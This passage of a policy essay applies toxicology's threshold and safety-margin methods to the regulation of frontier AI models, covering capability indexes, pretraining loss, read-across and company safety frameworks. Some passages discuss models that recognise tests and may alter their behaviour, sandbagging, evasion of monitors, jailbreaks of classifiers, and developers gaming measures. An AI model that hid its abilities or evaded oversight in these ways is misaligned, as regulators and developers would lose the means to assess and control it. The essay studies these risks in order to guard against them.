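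To turn the index into something like a Cramer threshold, a regulator could copy the method that Munro and colleagues used on 613 chemicals. Suppose evaluators have tested 100 models and found that 20 can help with biological weapons. The regulator would rank those 20 by their general score and draw the line at the fifth percentile, so that only one dangerous model in twenty falls below it. Because 5% of 20 is one model, the line would depend on a single model's score. The same weakness made toxicologists distrust the threshold for Class II.

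The regulator would also need to notice when progress speeds up and the line goes out of date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it covers as in the two before, and dates the change to April 2024. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of speed within two or three months. But their method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change in speed, so a detected speedup could prompt a review of the line but shouldn't move it automatically.

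### Perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different number in November 2026. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen:

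loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to the correct continuation on three occasions, its loss is 0.92. Its perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5, as if it were choosing among that many equally likely options. A lower loss means better predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. As a first step, Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) links to groundbreaking results in mathematics. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's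 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up.

Loss has advantages for sorting untested models. It summarizes broad ability in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as exams do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It might give early warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is much better than compute for this purpose because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

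Anthropic disagreed about using it as a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but objects that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
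|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (2024) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (2025) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Loss and score improve together over a long period, as GPT-6.2 Astra's large lead on both shows. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, more than twice the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, two of Anthropic's 2026 models. A threshold at a loss of 0.88 would have flagged GPT-4.5 but missed o3, which is more capable.

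According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it is likely to be capable of, but not the most. A regulator can therefore use a low loss to put a model in a strict class, which requires evidence that the model has at least a certain level of capability. A lenient class requires evidence that the model does not exceed a certain level, and neither a high loss nor low training compute provides it.

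Developers could also manipulate the measure. A company that wanted a lenient class could easily make its loss look high, for example by changing how it reduces the size of the training steps towards the end of training, or by adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would sacrifice nothing they value. To look weak on a capability index, however, it would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test, and an auditor could catch cheating by testing the product.

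Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could be more dangerous. 机器之心 reports that in Anthropic's automated audits of four related models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misbehaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. It may have behaved well for that reason. OpenAI's side also has evidence, since models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. A lenient class defined by loss would create the same incentive as a cap, because a developer could stay in it by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

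Practical problems remain even if a regulator uses loss only as a warning sign. Each company measures it on its own data, in its own units, so nobody can compare a Claude model's 0.237 with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) say that OpenAI's test data come from its own code, and calculate that its loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The capability index hasn't sped up nearly as much, so a given drop in loss doesn't always correspond to the same gain on the index.

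No one knows in advance which dangers appear at which loss. thezvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on OpenAI's graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where." Toxicologists at least have measured doses for each Cramer class.

Kaplan would combine several measures: loss as an early warning, a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants monitoring and AI's share of development work to get at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. For an untested model from an unknown developer, a regulator would often have only the capability index, because anyone with access to the model can calculate it.

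### Read-across from one model to another

The closest counterpart to read-across in AI regulation is in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, a developer can skip independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The model has to meet three conditions:

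1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The two models have no known differences, in their design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk, and there is no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

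The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in the comparison.

These conditions would have been useful for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released without published safety tests of its own. If Pro was the ordinary version doing more reasoning, the first condition might hold. The second probably wouldn't, because the extra reasoning is meant to raise scores. OpenAI would have had to show that the gains were minor or get outsiders to test Pro.

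The benchmark condition is only as reliable as the benchmarks. Two models that both score 90% on MMLU could be far apart in ability, since the exam can't measure differences above 93%. A developer that wants the exemption also has a reason to put little effort into elicitation for the new model. Several minor gains can add up to a major one, so comparing every new model with the original reference is much safer than comparing it with its immediate predecessor.

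A model can serve as a reference if it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or if it was on the market before the Code came out, even if nobody has tested it for the danger in question. In either case, the developer must know enough about the model to make the comparison, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

If people have used a model for two years without visible disaster, it is sensible to argue that a slightly weaker one adds little risk, because anyone with bad intentions could already use the first. The argument is strongest when the older model has downloadable weights, which will stay available whatever the regulator decides. It is weaker when the company has since withdrawn the older model. It also depends on taking the absence of known harm as evidence of safety, as American law did in 1976 with the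 chemicals already in use. Would-be attackers may not have worked out yet how to use the older model, and a new one that is easier to run or combine with other tools could help them even if it scores no higher.

### What corresponds to exposure

To clear a chemical, an assessor has to know how much of it people take in as well as its Cramer class. For a model, the obvious substitute for intake is the number of users. The AI Act's annex lists this as a criterion for putting a smaller model in the systemic-risk class, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

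The risk of deliberate misuse depends on how many people use the model. Suppose that one user in ten million would try to cause mass casualties, and that the model raises such a person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. With 100 million users, the expected result would be about 10 attempts and 0.01 extra successes. With 10,000 users, it would be 0.001 attempts and a one-in-a-million chance of an extra success, which is the level of risk that FDA chose to ignore for packaging.

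The comparison is weak, though, because attackers look for a model that will help them, while nobody looks for contaminated cereal. If only one small service offers a capable model without filters, many of the ten attackers may end up there. A microgram of a packaging compound also does little by itself, whereas one harmful answer to one person may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Limiting the number of users makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't reduce its severity.

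Checking who the users are would therefore do more than limiting how many there are. When anyone can download the weights, a regulator can't do either. The number of users is then unknown and the developer can't reduce it, so it would be prudent to assume the highest exposure from the day of release.

Tools and autonomy are harder to classify as either capability or exposure. A model that can run code, order supplies or work for days without supervision has more contact with the world, which resembles exposure. But tools also change what the model can do, and Ho and colleagues warn that test results depend on the software around a model and on how much computing power it is given to answer. The annex to the AI Act lists tools and autonomy under capabilities. A toxicologist can assess how toxic a cereal is without considering the spoon, but an assessor of an AI model has to specify the tools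 before judging its capability, and judge it again when the developer adds a new tool.

Counting customers would also miss models that companies use only internally. In late 2026 Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models with no outside users. The best scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. For the risks that AI speeds up its own development beyond human control or that a model escapes supervision, exposure depends on how many copies the company runs and what it lets them change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

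### Models that no lenient class should admit

EFSA excludes several groups of chemicals from the threshold scheme because the data don't cover them or because they are unusually potent. A scheme for AI models would need exclusions for the same reasons.

Specialised biology models are the clearest case. Developers train them on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, usually with far less computing power than a leading chatbot needs. General tests don't apply to them, so they have no score on a capability index. Yet a model that helps design proteins could conceivably help somebody alter a virus. The Biden administration recognised this risk in its October 2023 executive order, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.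 The EU's rules for general-purpose models usually don't cover biology models either, because a model that produces only protein sequences isn't general-purpose.

Distilled models should also stay out of any lenient class that depends on compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model gets much of its ability from compute that somebody else used. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their estimate of k for this reason. European law counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards a model's total, but a company that trains on another company's published outputs may not know how much compute was used to produce them.

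A few hours of fine-tuning on virology papers, or on examples that teach a model not to refuse, can also make the model more dangerous. This extra training hardly changes the compute total and may not change a general score. The original model's test results are a poor guide to the danger that fine-tuning adds.

New training methods are harder to list because nobody knows them in advance. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in late 2024. Ho and colleagues extrapolated from data up to September 2024, and their forecast for the following year was too low. Every later model that set a new high on their scale was a reasoning model. A regulator could require developers to report any substantial change in training method, and could treat the first models that use it as unclassified until somebody has tested a few.

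### Too few models and no measured harms

Even with these exclusions, the statistics behind the Cramer thresholds have no real equivalent for AI. Munro and colleagues had 613 chemicals, and critics still worried that the sample wasn't representative. Ho and colleagues used 179 models, which aren't independent of one another in the way chemicals are. A handful of companies build most of the important models, often by improving the previous version, and they train on similar text and copy one another's methods.

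Related items carry less information than independent ones. If the errors of n items all have a correlation of r with each other, an average over them is only as precise as an average over this many independent items:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between models is just 0.1, 179 models provide only as much evidence as about 9.5 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown and surely differs from pair to pair, but if it is close to 0.1, a regulator would have less evidence than Munro's 28 chemicals provide for Class II. The drift calculation has even less evidence behind it, because all twelve Llama models used to estimate k come from one company, Meta.

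The choice of which models to test probably makes a threshold too lenient, whereas toxicology's preference for testing suspect chemicals made the Class III threshold stricter. AI companies concentrate their testing on their strongest general models, so a weaker or more specialised model with one dangerous ability may never enter the data. A threshold set at the lowest-scoring model known to be dangerous would then be too high, and the lenient class would include some dangerous models.

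AI evaluations also have no measured harm comparable to the liver damage in rats. Evaluators can count how many virology questions a model answers or measure how much faster novices complete a laboratory task with its help, but they can't observe how often such a model leads to an epidemic, and it would be unacceptable to let enough cases occur to find out. A regulator could still calculate the fifth percentile of general scores among models that pass some test of dangerous ability, but converting that percentile of test results into a probability of harm would be a matter of judgement.

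Finally, chemists apply the Cramer thresholds to new substances that mostly resemble old ones, and EFSA won't apply its thresholds to a substance unlike any in the data behind them. Each new leading AI model, however, is meant to exceed every model in the database. Ho and colleagues found that the best score rises by about 0.55 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Under EFSA's rule, a regulator could sort small and ordinary models into classes, but never the most capable model.

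## Margins for incomplete evaluations of AI models

A leading AI model is too unlike its predecessors to qualify for a lenient class, so its developer has to test it, and the tests are never complete. A toxicologist with an incomplete set of studies would divide the result by an uncertainty factor. The EU asks AI developers for something similar. Under Measure 4.1 of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer defines tiers of capability for each major risk, explains when each tier is acceptable, and keeps a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for three things:

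- changes in the model, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment
- errors in the assessment, such as weak elicitation, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been
- safeguards that fail because people get around them or switch them off

The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk, and gives no number or unit for it. Before release, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that details its margins and describes the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model would no longer hold. Officials can therefore check the developer's reasoning, but they have no standard figure, such as the factor of 100 that food regulators use, to compare the margins with.

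### How companies fill the gap

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can copy, repeats the Code's wording on margins without adding a number, but its example tiers suggest a scale. In these tiers, a model becomes a serious cyber risk when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The same length applies to machine-learning projects. For biology, the template compares a model with those of several developers that had already adopted strict safeguards as a precaution. A model that matches theirs on biology tests counts as equally risky unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise.

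The template also lists weaknesses in safeguards that should influence the margin. Users can rephrase a harmful request so that it looks innocent, or split it into harmless pieces and give them to different models. A company may ban a user only after the damage is done. The margin for these weaknesses needs a different unit from the margin for a model's hidden abilities. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, someone who tries 100 unrelated wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. That chance is the same if the model is far below a capability tier, but the answer can do less harm.

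Early company policies included numerical margins. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, roughly the amount of computing a model would have needed to reach the same ability without improvements in training methods. Its tests were designed to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute that called for stronger protections. Anthropic would run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months in case fine-tuning or tools had improved.

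If the dangerous level is 60 units of effective compute, the alarm is at 10. A model at 9.9 passes. Anthropic tests it again after a fourfold increase, at 39.6, and the alarm goes off. Effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches 60, which gives staff time to finish the tests while training continues. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, had the same sixfold buffer but aimed for tests only after every sixfold increase. The model at 9.9 would next be tested at 59.4, just below the dangerous level.

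Both companies explained the buffer by their testing schedules and gave no data on how wrong earlier tests had been. Toxicologists do much the same when a study finds harm at every dose, dividing by the spacing between doses.

Two estimates by Ho and colleagues make it possible to convert the buffer into task length. One relates compute to their capability score (k = 0.168), and the other relates that score to the length of task a model can complete (3.69). Together they give:

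growth in task length = (growth in effective compute)^(0.168 × 3.69) = (growth in effective compute)^0.62

A sixfold buffer therefore corresponds to a threefold difference in task length. The best models gain that much in six or seven months at the average pace Ho and colleagues measured. The conversion is rough because k comes from only twelve Llama models.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". The company also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. In place of the buffer, it promised to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities.

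The old buffer could also miss large gains in capability, though this became clear only later. Anthropic had suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as pretraining loss, which would have shown almost no change between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the far more capable o3. Only the three-month time limit would have prompted new tests.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still mentions a "safety buffer" but no longer gives its size. The company sets "alert thresholds", which may draw on expert judgement as well as test results. If progress speeds up, it tightens the thresholds or tests more often. It can also move a threshold after a model has reached it, if staff conclude that the model is still far from the dangerous level.

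| Policy | When the developer tests or reports | Size of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4-fold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6-fold |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6-fold rise, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6-fold, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Every 4-fold rise, or 6 months of later improvements | No number |
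| METR's template, November 2025 | Light tests at every 2-fold rise, and usually a full assessment of the best model every 6 months | No number |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, then after material gains | No number |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A report on all models every 3 to 6 months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable release | No number |

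GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reviews Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as a whole and concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. That is a fair defence of dropping a number nobody could justify. But outsiders can't easily tell when a company has used up a margin of no stated size, whereas with the number they could at least have asked whether a model was within a factor of six of the limit.

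### Gains from better elicitation

The best-known estimate of how much elicitation can add to a model's abilities is now dated. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), reviewed techniques such as better prompting, tools and choosing the best of several answers. They expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A single good technique could therefore have exceeded a sixfold buffer. By the conversion above, five- and twentyfold gains in compute correspond to tasks about 2.7 and 6.4 times as long.

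Anthropic's 2023 policy accounted for cheap techniques of this kind by requiring stronger protections for a model if anyone could bring out a dangerous ability for less than 1% of its training cost. The company later dropped that figure along with the buffer, and promised to match in its tests the effort it expected from real adversaries. This aim is more sensible, since a state intelligence service can spend far more than a lone criminal, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

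Developers' reports show that elicitation work is uneven. Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compares the elicitation methods that eight developers reported for their 2025 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several, including tools, longer reasoning and repeated attempts. The comparison found no mention of any methods for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A policy commitment to full elicitation doesn't guarantee that a developer will describe its methods when it reports results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such a commitment in seven of twelve safety policies, including Meta's.

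Repeated attempts alone can change a result completely. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve tries at some hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50. If a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts and the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − 0.9^n

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 41% in five attempts, 72% in twelve and over 99% in fifty. The higher figures are more relevant to hacking, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again. In biology, a failed attempt may take weeks and leave no clue about what went wrong, so counting the best of fifty attempts would exaggerate the danger.

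Companies have sometimes relied on their models being far from dangerous capabilities. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the 2024 changes, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation". The employee added that the results were far enough below the company's thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed them over. This reasoning is sound for a weak model, but it gets weaker with every new model because the distance shrinks even if the tests don't improve.

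Google DeepMind tries to test its models cautiously because other people may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than the company does in its tests. It sees less need for this caution with automated AI research, because it doesn't expect any other group to work much harder at that than it does. The margin for elicitation can therefore differ between dangers, even for the same model.

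### Gains after release

A model can also improve after the assessment, through further training, new tools or more running time. The clearest measurement of such improvement since 2025 comes from the figures Kaplan published, which show a 22-point rise from GPT-4o through o1 to o3. The three models have nearly equal loss, which suggests but does not prove that OpenAI built them on much the same pretrained model and that most of the gain came from later training and longer reasoning.

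Under European rules, such a series may count as a single model. METR's template quotes the European Commission's guidelines, which treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A margin that covered the whole series in advance would need to be very large. The Code of Practice avoids this by requiring lighter tests at set points during a model's life and a new full assessment after major changes. The margin then needs to cover only what might happen before the next assessment.

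This works as long as the company controls the model. Suppose, for illustration, that outside improvements double the task length a model can handle every six months. If the model is reassessed every six months, the allowance for later gains is a factor of 2. For downloadable weights that people use for two years, it is 2^4, or 16, because the developer can't recall the copies if a later test goes badly. Improvements would probably slow as people ran out of ideas for an ageing model, so 16 may be too high, but the developer can't correct the figure after release if it turns out to be too low.

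### From test tasks to real harm

METR warns in its template that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to the capacity for real-world harm. Scores can overstate the risk because test problems usually have a clear goal and an automatic check for success, while a real network has confusing records, staff who may notice an intruder and no signal that the attack is finished. Scores can also understate the risk, because a model that fails a complete task may still solve the one step that an attacker couldn't.

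METR measured a gap of this kind for ordinary programming. In its trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. They expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, but took 19% longer when they could use them. The models of the time scored well on coding tests, so the trial shows that a good score can coincide with no practical benefit. The 19% figure is no guide to how much current models would help an attacker, because models have improved a great deal since and the programmers, working on familiar code, needed little advice.

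Companies often define the capability levels they worry about by what people could do with a model's help. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Exam scores don't directly measure this. A controlled trial of people doing safe laboratory work is closer to the real situation, but it doesn't involve terrorists or weapons. Experts still have to judge how much those differences matter, and they can reasonably disagree.

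### Models that behave differently when tested

The errors discussed so far have a plausible range, so a numerical margin can cover them. A margin is much harder to set for a model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, as Fable 5.2 may have done in Anthropic's audits. Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code lists deception by the model among the errors that developers must minimise, and Google DeepMind now tracks models' capacity for stealth and awareness of their situation as a separate risk level.

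A larger factor doesn't solve this problem. If a model that could complete a 40-hour task performs like one limited to 10 minutes, the result is wrong by a factor of 240, and testers can't tell that from the result. For a similar reason, EFSA doesn't apply its thresholds to chemicals that accumulate in the body. The equivalent for AI would be to disregard the test result when there is good evidence that the model altered its performance, and to rely on other protections until testers have a result they can trust.

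Anthropic recommends that developers take this possibility seriously once AI does much of the work of a large research team. By then, AI systems may also do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and Anthropic wants developers to consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. Its recommended safeguards include monitoring what models do inside the developer's company and restricting what they can change. These safeguards reduce the harm a model could do even if its developer has misjudged its abilities.

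### A worked margin

A margin has to be measured on some scale, and task length is the most convenient one available. In this example, the level to stay below is METR's example tier for cyberattacks, eight hours (480 minutes) at 50% reliability. By late 2026 the leading models could do software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the model in this example is a weaker one. In tests, it completes half of the hacking tasks that take an expert 30 minutes. The question is whether 30 minutes is far enough below 480 minutes.

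All the allowances below are invented. Each is a number to multiply the measured task length by:

| Source of error | Illustrative median | Illustrative 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation by a determined user | 1.5 | 3 |
| Gains in the six months before the next assessment | 2 | 4 |
| Difference between test tasks and real attacks | 1 | 4 |

The best single estimate of the total is 1.5 × 2 × 1 = 3, which puts the model at 90 minutes. To be more careful, the developer could multiply the three high values, 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, and conclude that the model might manage 24 hours. But as with uncertainty factors in toxicology, it is unlikely that every error is large at once if the errors are independent. Assume that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 95th percentiles are 2, 2 and 4 times their medians, or 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60 in base-10 logarithms, and the combined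 distance is:

√(0.30² + 0.30² + 0.60²) = 0.74

Since 10^0.74 is about 5.5, the 95th percentile of the total is about 3 × 5.5 = 16.5. A model passes with 95% confidence if its measured task length is below about 29 minutes (480 ÷ 16.5). This model's measured task length is 30 minutes, so it narrowly fails.

The result depends heavily on whether the errors are correlated. Some models may respond unusually well to tools and extra running time. Testers who use too little of either will underestimate these models, which will also improve more after release. On the other hand, a trick that testers miss and users discover after release can be counted in both allowances, although the model gains from it only once. If testers have left out a lot, there may be less to discover later, which would make the correlation negative.

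| How the errors are related | Margin for 95% confidence | Longest measured task that passes | Chance that a model measured at 60 minutes exceeds eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation and later gains correlated at −0.5, the rest independent | 14 | 34 minutes | 15% |
| All independent | 16 | 29 minutes | 17% |
| All correlated at 0.5 | 30 | 16 minutes | 24% |
| All perfectly correlated | 48 | 10 minutes | 28% |

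The same 30-minute model passes in the first row and fails badly in the last. Developers would have reason to prefer the first row, and hardly anyone has data that could prove them wrong.

As in toxicology, more evidence can help a product even when the new result looks worse. Suppose the developer repeats the tests with good tools, many attempts and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and does this thoroughly enough that no allowance for elicitation is needed. The measured task length rises from 30 minutes to 45. But the 95% margin, with the other errors still independent, falls from 16 to 9.4. This raises the limit for passing to 51 minutes, so the model, which failed before, now passes. If the better tests had measured 60 minutes, it would have failed by more than before. Developers therefore have a reason to test well, as long as the regulator applies the full allowance to those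 who don't.

A realistic trial could help about as much. If exercises on realistic networks reduced the third allowance from 4 to 2 at the 95th percentile, and everything else stayed as in the original example, the margin would fall to about 10 and the limit would rise to 48 minutes.

### Whether a factor of ten means anything

Critics of such calculations can object that there is no accepted scale connecting test scores with harm. A tenth of a dose always contains a tenth as much of the chemical, but the meaning of a factor of ten for an AI model depends on what the developer chose to measure. By the conversion from Ho and colleagues' estimates, ten times the effective compute corresponds to only about four times the task length, while ten times the task length takes about 41 times the compute. Two developers could therefore each report a tenfold margin under the Code and mean very different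 things.

Dividing a score makes no sense on some scales. A tenth of an 80% exam score is 8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four options per question. Capability indexes have an arbitrary zero, so a developer can subtract points from a score but can't meaningfully divide it by ten.

Agreeing to measure capability by task length would settle the unit but not how harm depends on it. An attack might depend on one step that takes an expert 40 hours. Increasing the length of task a model can complete from one hour to eight would then add little danger, and increasing it from eight to 40 would add most of it. Harm from chemicals can also jump at a certain dose, but toxicologists can observe the jump in rats, whereas nobody can observe a series of AI-assisted attacks to find the task length at which harm jumps.

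Defenders can reply that toxicology's factor of 100 was useful even though the FDA's toxicologists suspected that they had picked it first and justified it later. It applied equally to every company, it gave researchers something definite to check, and later studies showed roughly how many chemicals it covered. On this view, a regulator could pick a reasonable number for AI models now and correct it as evidence comes in.

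A regulator could check some parts of the margin without waiting for a disaster. It could have developers retest each model a year after release with the best methods then available, and divide the new task length by the original one. Dourson and Stara made a similar comparison using 52 pairs of short and long animal studies. With ratios from 19 models, the chance that the next model's ratio is larger than all of them is one in 20, if that model resembles the earlier ones. Under the Code, developers are already supposed to consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments. New training methods could still make the old ratios misleading, as reasoning models would have done in 2024, so the regulator would have to keep having models retested.

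The reply is much weaker for the step from test tasks to real harm. However the number 100 was chosen, toxicologists used it to divide a dose that they had tested for damage in living animals, and they could later compare animals with people. No later test will provide an equivalent comparison for an AI-assisted epidemic. Trials with volunteers can narrow the range, but the last part of the factor will remain a judgement about how much risk to accept. A developer that reports one combined number hides how much of it is judgement.

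The factor of 100 has lasted seventy years partly because regulators applied it to companies that complained about it. Anthropic was free to remove the factor of six that it had to follow, and that factor lasted thirteen months.

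## Strict safeguards until tests rule the danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without being sure the model needed them, because its tests couldn't settle whether the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would go further and keep some models off the market until a regulator is satisfied with them.

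### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. Level 2, the baseline, required training models to refuse dangerous requests and having enough security to stop opportunistic thieves. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic science education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to apply Level 3 to any model that had reached this threshold and to any model it hadn't yet shown to be far enough below the threshold. Missing evidence therefore led to more protection, the opposite of its effect under EPA's unwritten practice with unstudied chemicals.

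The previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for Level 2 safeguards to suffice, but it had improved at test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company decided after that launch to put its next most advanced model under Level 3, even if it hadn't determined that the model needed it. Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet at some of the tasks, including some about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. In a trial that Anthropic described in the model's system card, people who used Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%.

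A good plan on paper doesn't show that its writer could carry it out in a laboratory, so this evidence was suggestive at best. Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. It released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and kept it at Level 2 because it had improved less and was far below the threshold.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers and block answers containing certain harmful information. To train them, Anthropic listed which uses it prohibits, which are clearly fine and which fall in between, and generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The experts Anthropic consulted thought attackers would mostly need help over a long period and many conversations, so the classifiers weren't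 meant to hide single facts such as the formula for sarin. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, ways of writing requests that reliably get past all the safeguards.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to report such jailbreaks, reviewed conversations with slower but more accurate systems, and planned to fix new weaknesses within days or weeks. Organisations with a legitimate need for the blocked information could get exemptions from some blocks after Anthropic had checked their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules.

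Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One required two people to authorise access. Another, still preliminary at launch, limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the files are so large, such a limit can give security staff much more time to notice a theft. Copying a hypothetical terabyte of weights takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, and almost four months at a hundredth of that speed.

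Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the Level 3 protections if it concluded that the model hadn't passed the threshold. It set no deadline and, unlike the regulators of nitrosamines, didn't specify what result would be enough.

Anthropic also had little commercial reason to settle the question. It had already built the classifiers, and its later models would probably need them anyway. The classifiers blocked a narrow range of conversations and added moderate computing costs. A developer can easily accept a strict default that burdens it so little, but it then has almost no incentive to find out whether the strictness is necessary.

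Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, both under Level 3. By then the company had halved the rate at which the classifiers flagged harmless conversations. This made the default less disruptive for users but did not change which models it covered.

### OpenAI's "High" and Google's early warnings

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its users. Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. One monitor checked whether a conversation was about biology, and a second, slower one judged whether the answers in those conversations were dangerous. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse requests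 for dangerous biological help and could ban users who kept making them.

OpenAI applied the same classification to the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August. In February 2026 it extended the approach to cybersecurity by treating the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in that category, again without definitive evidence.

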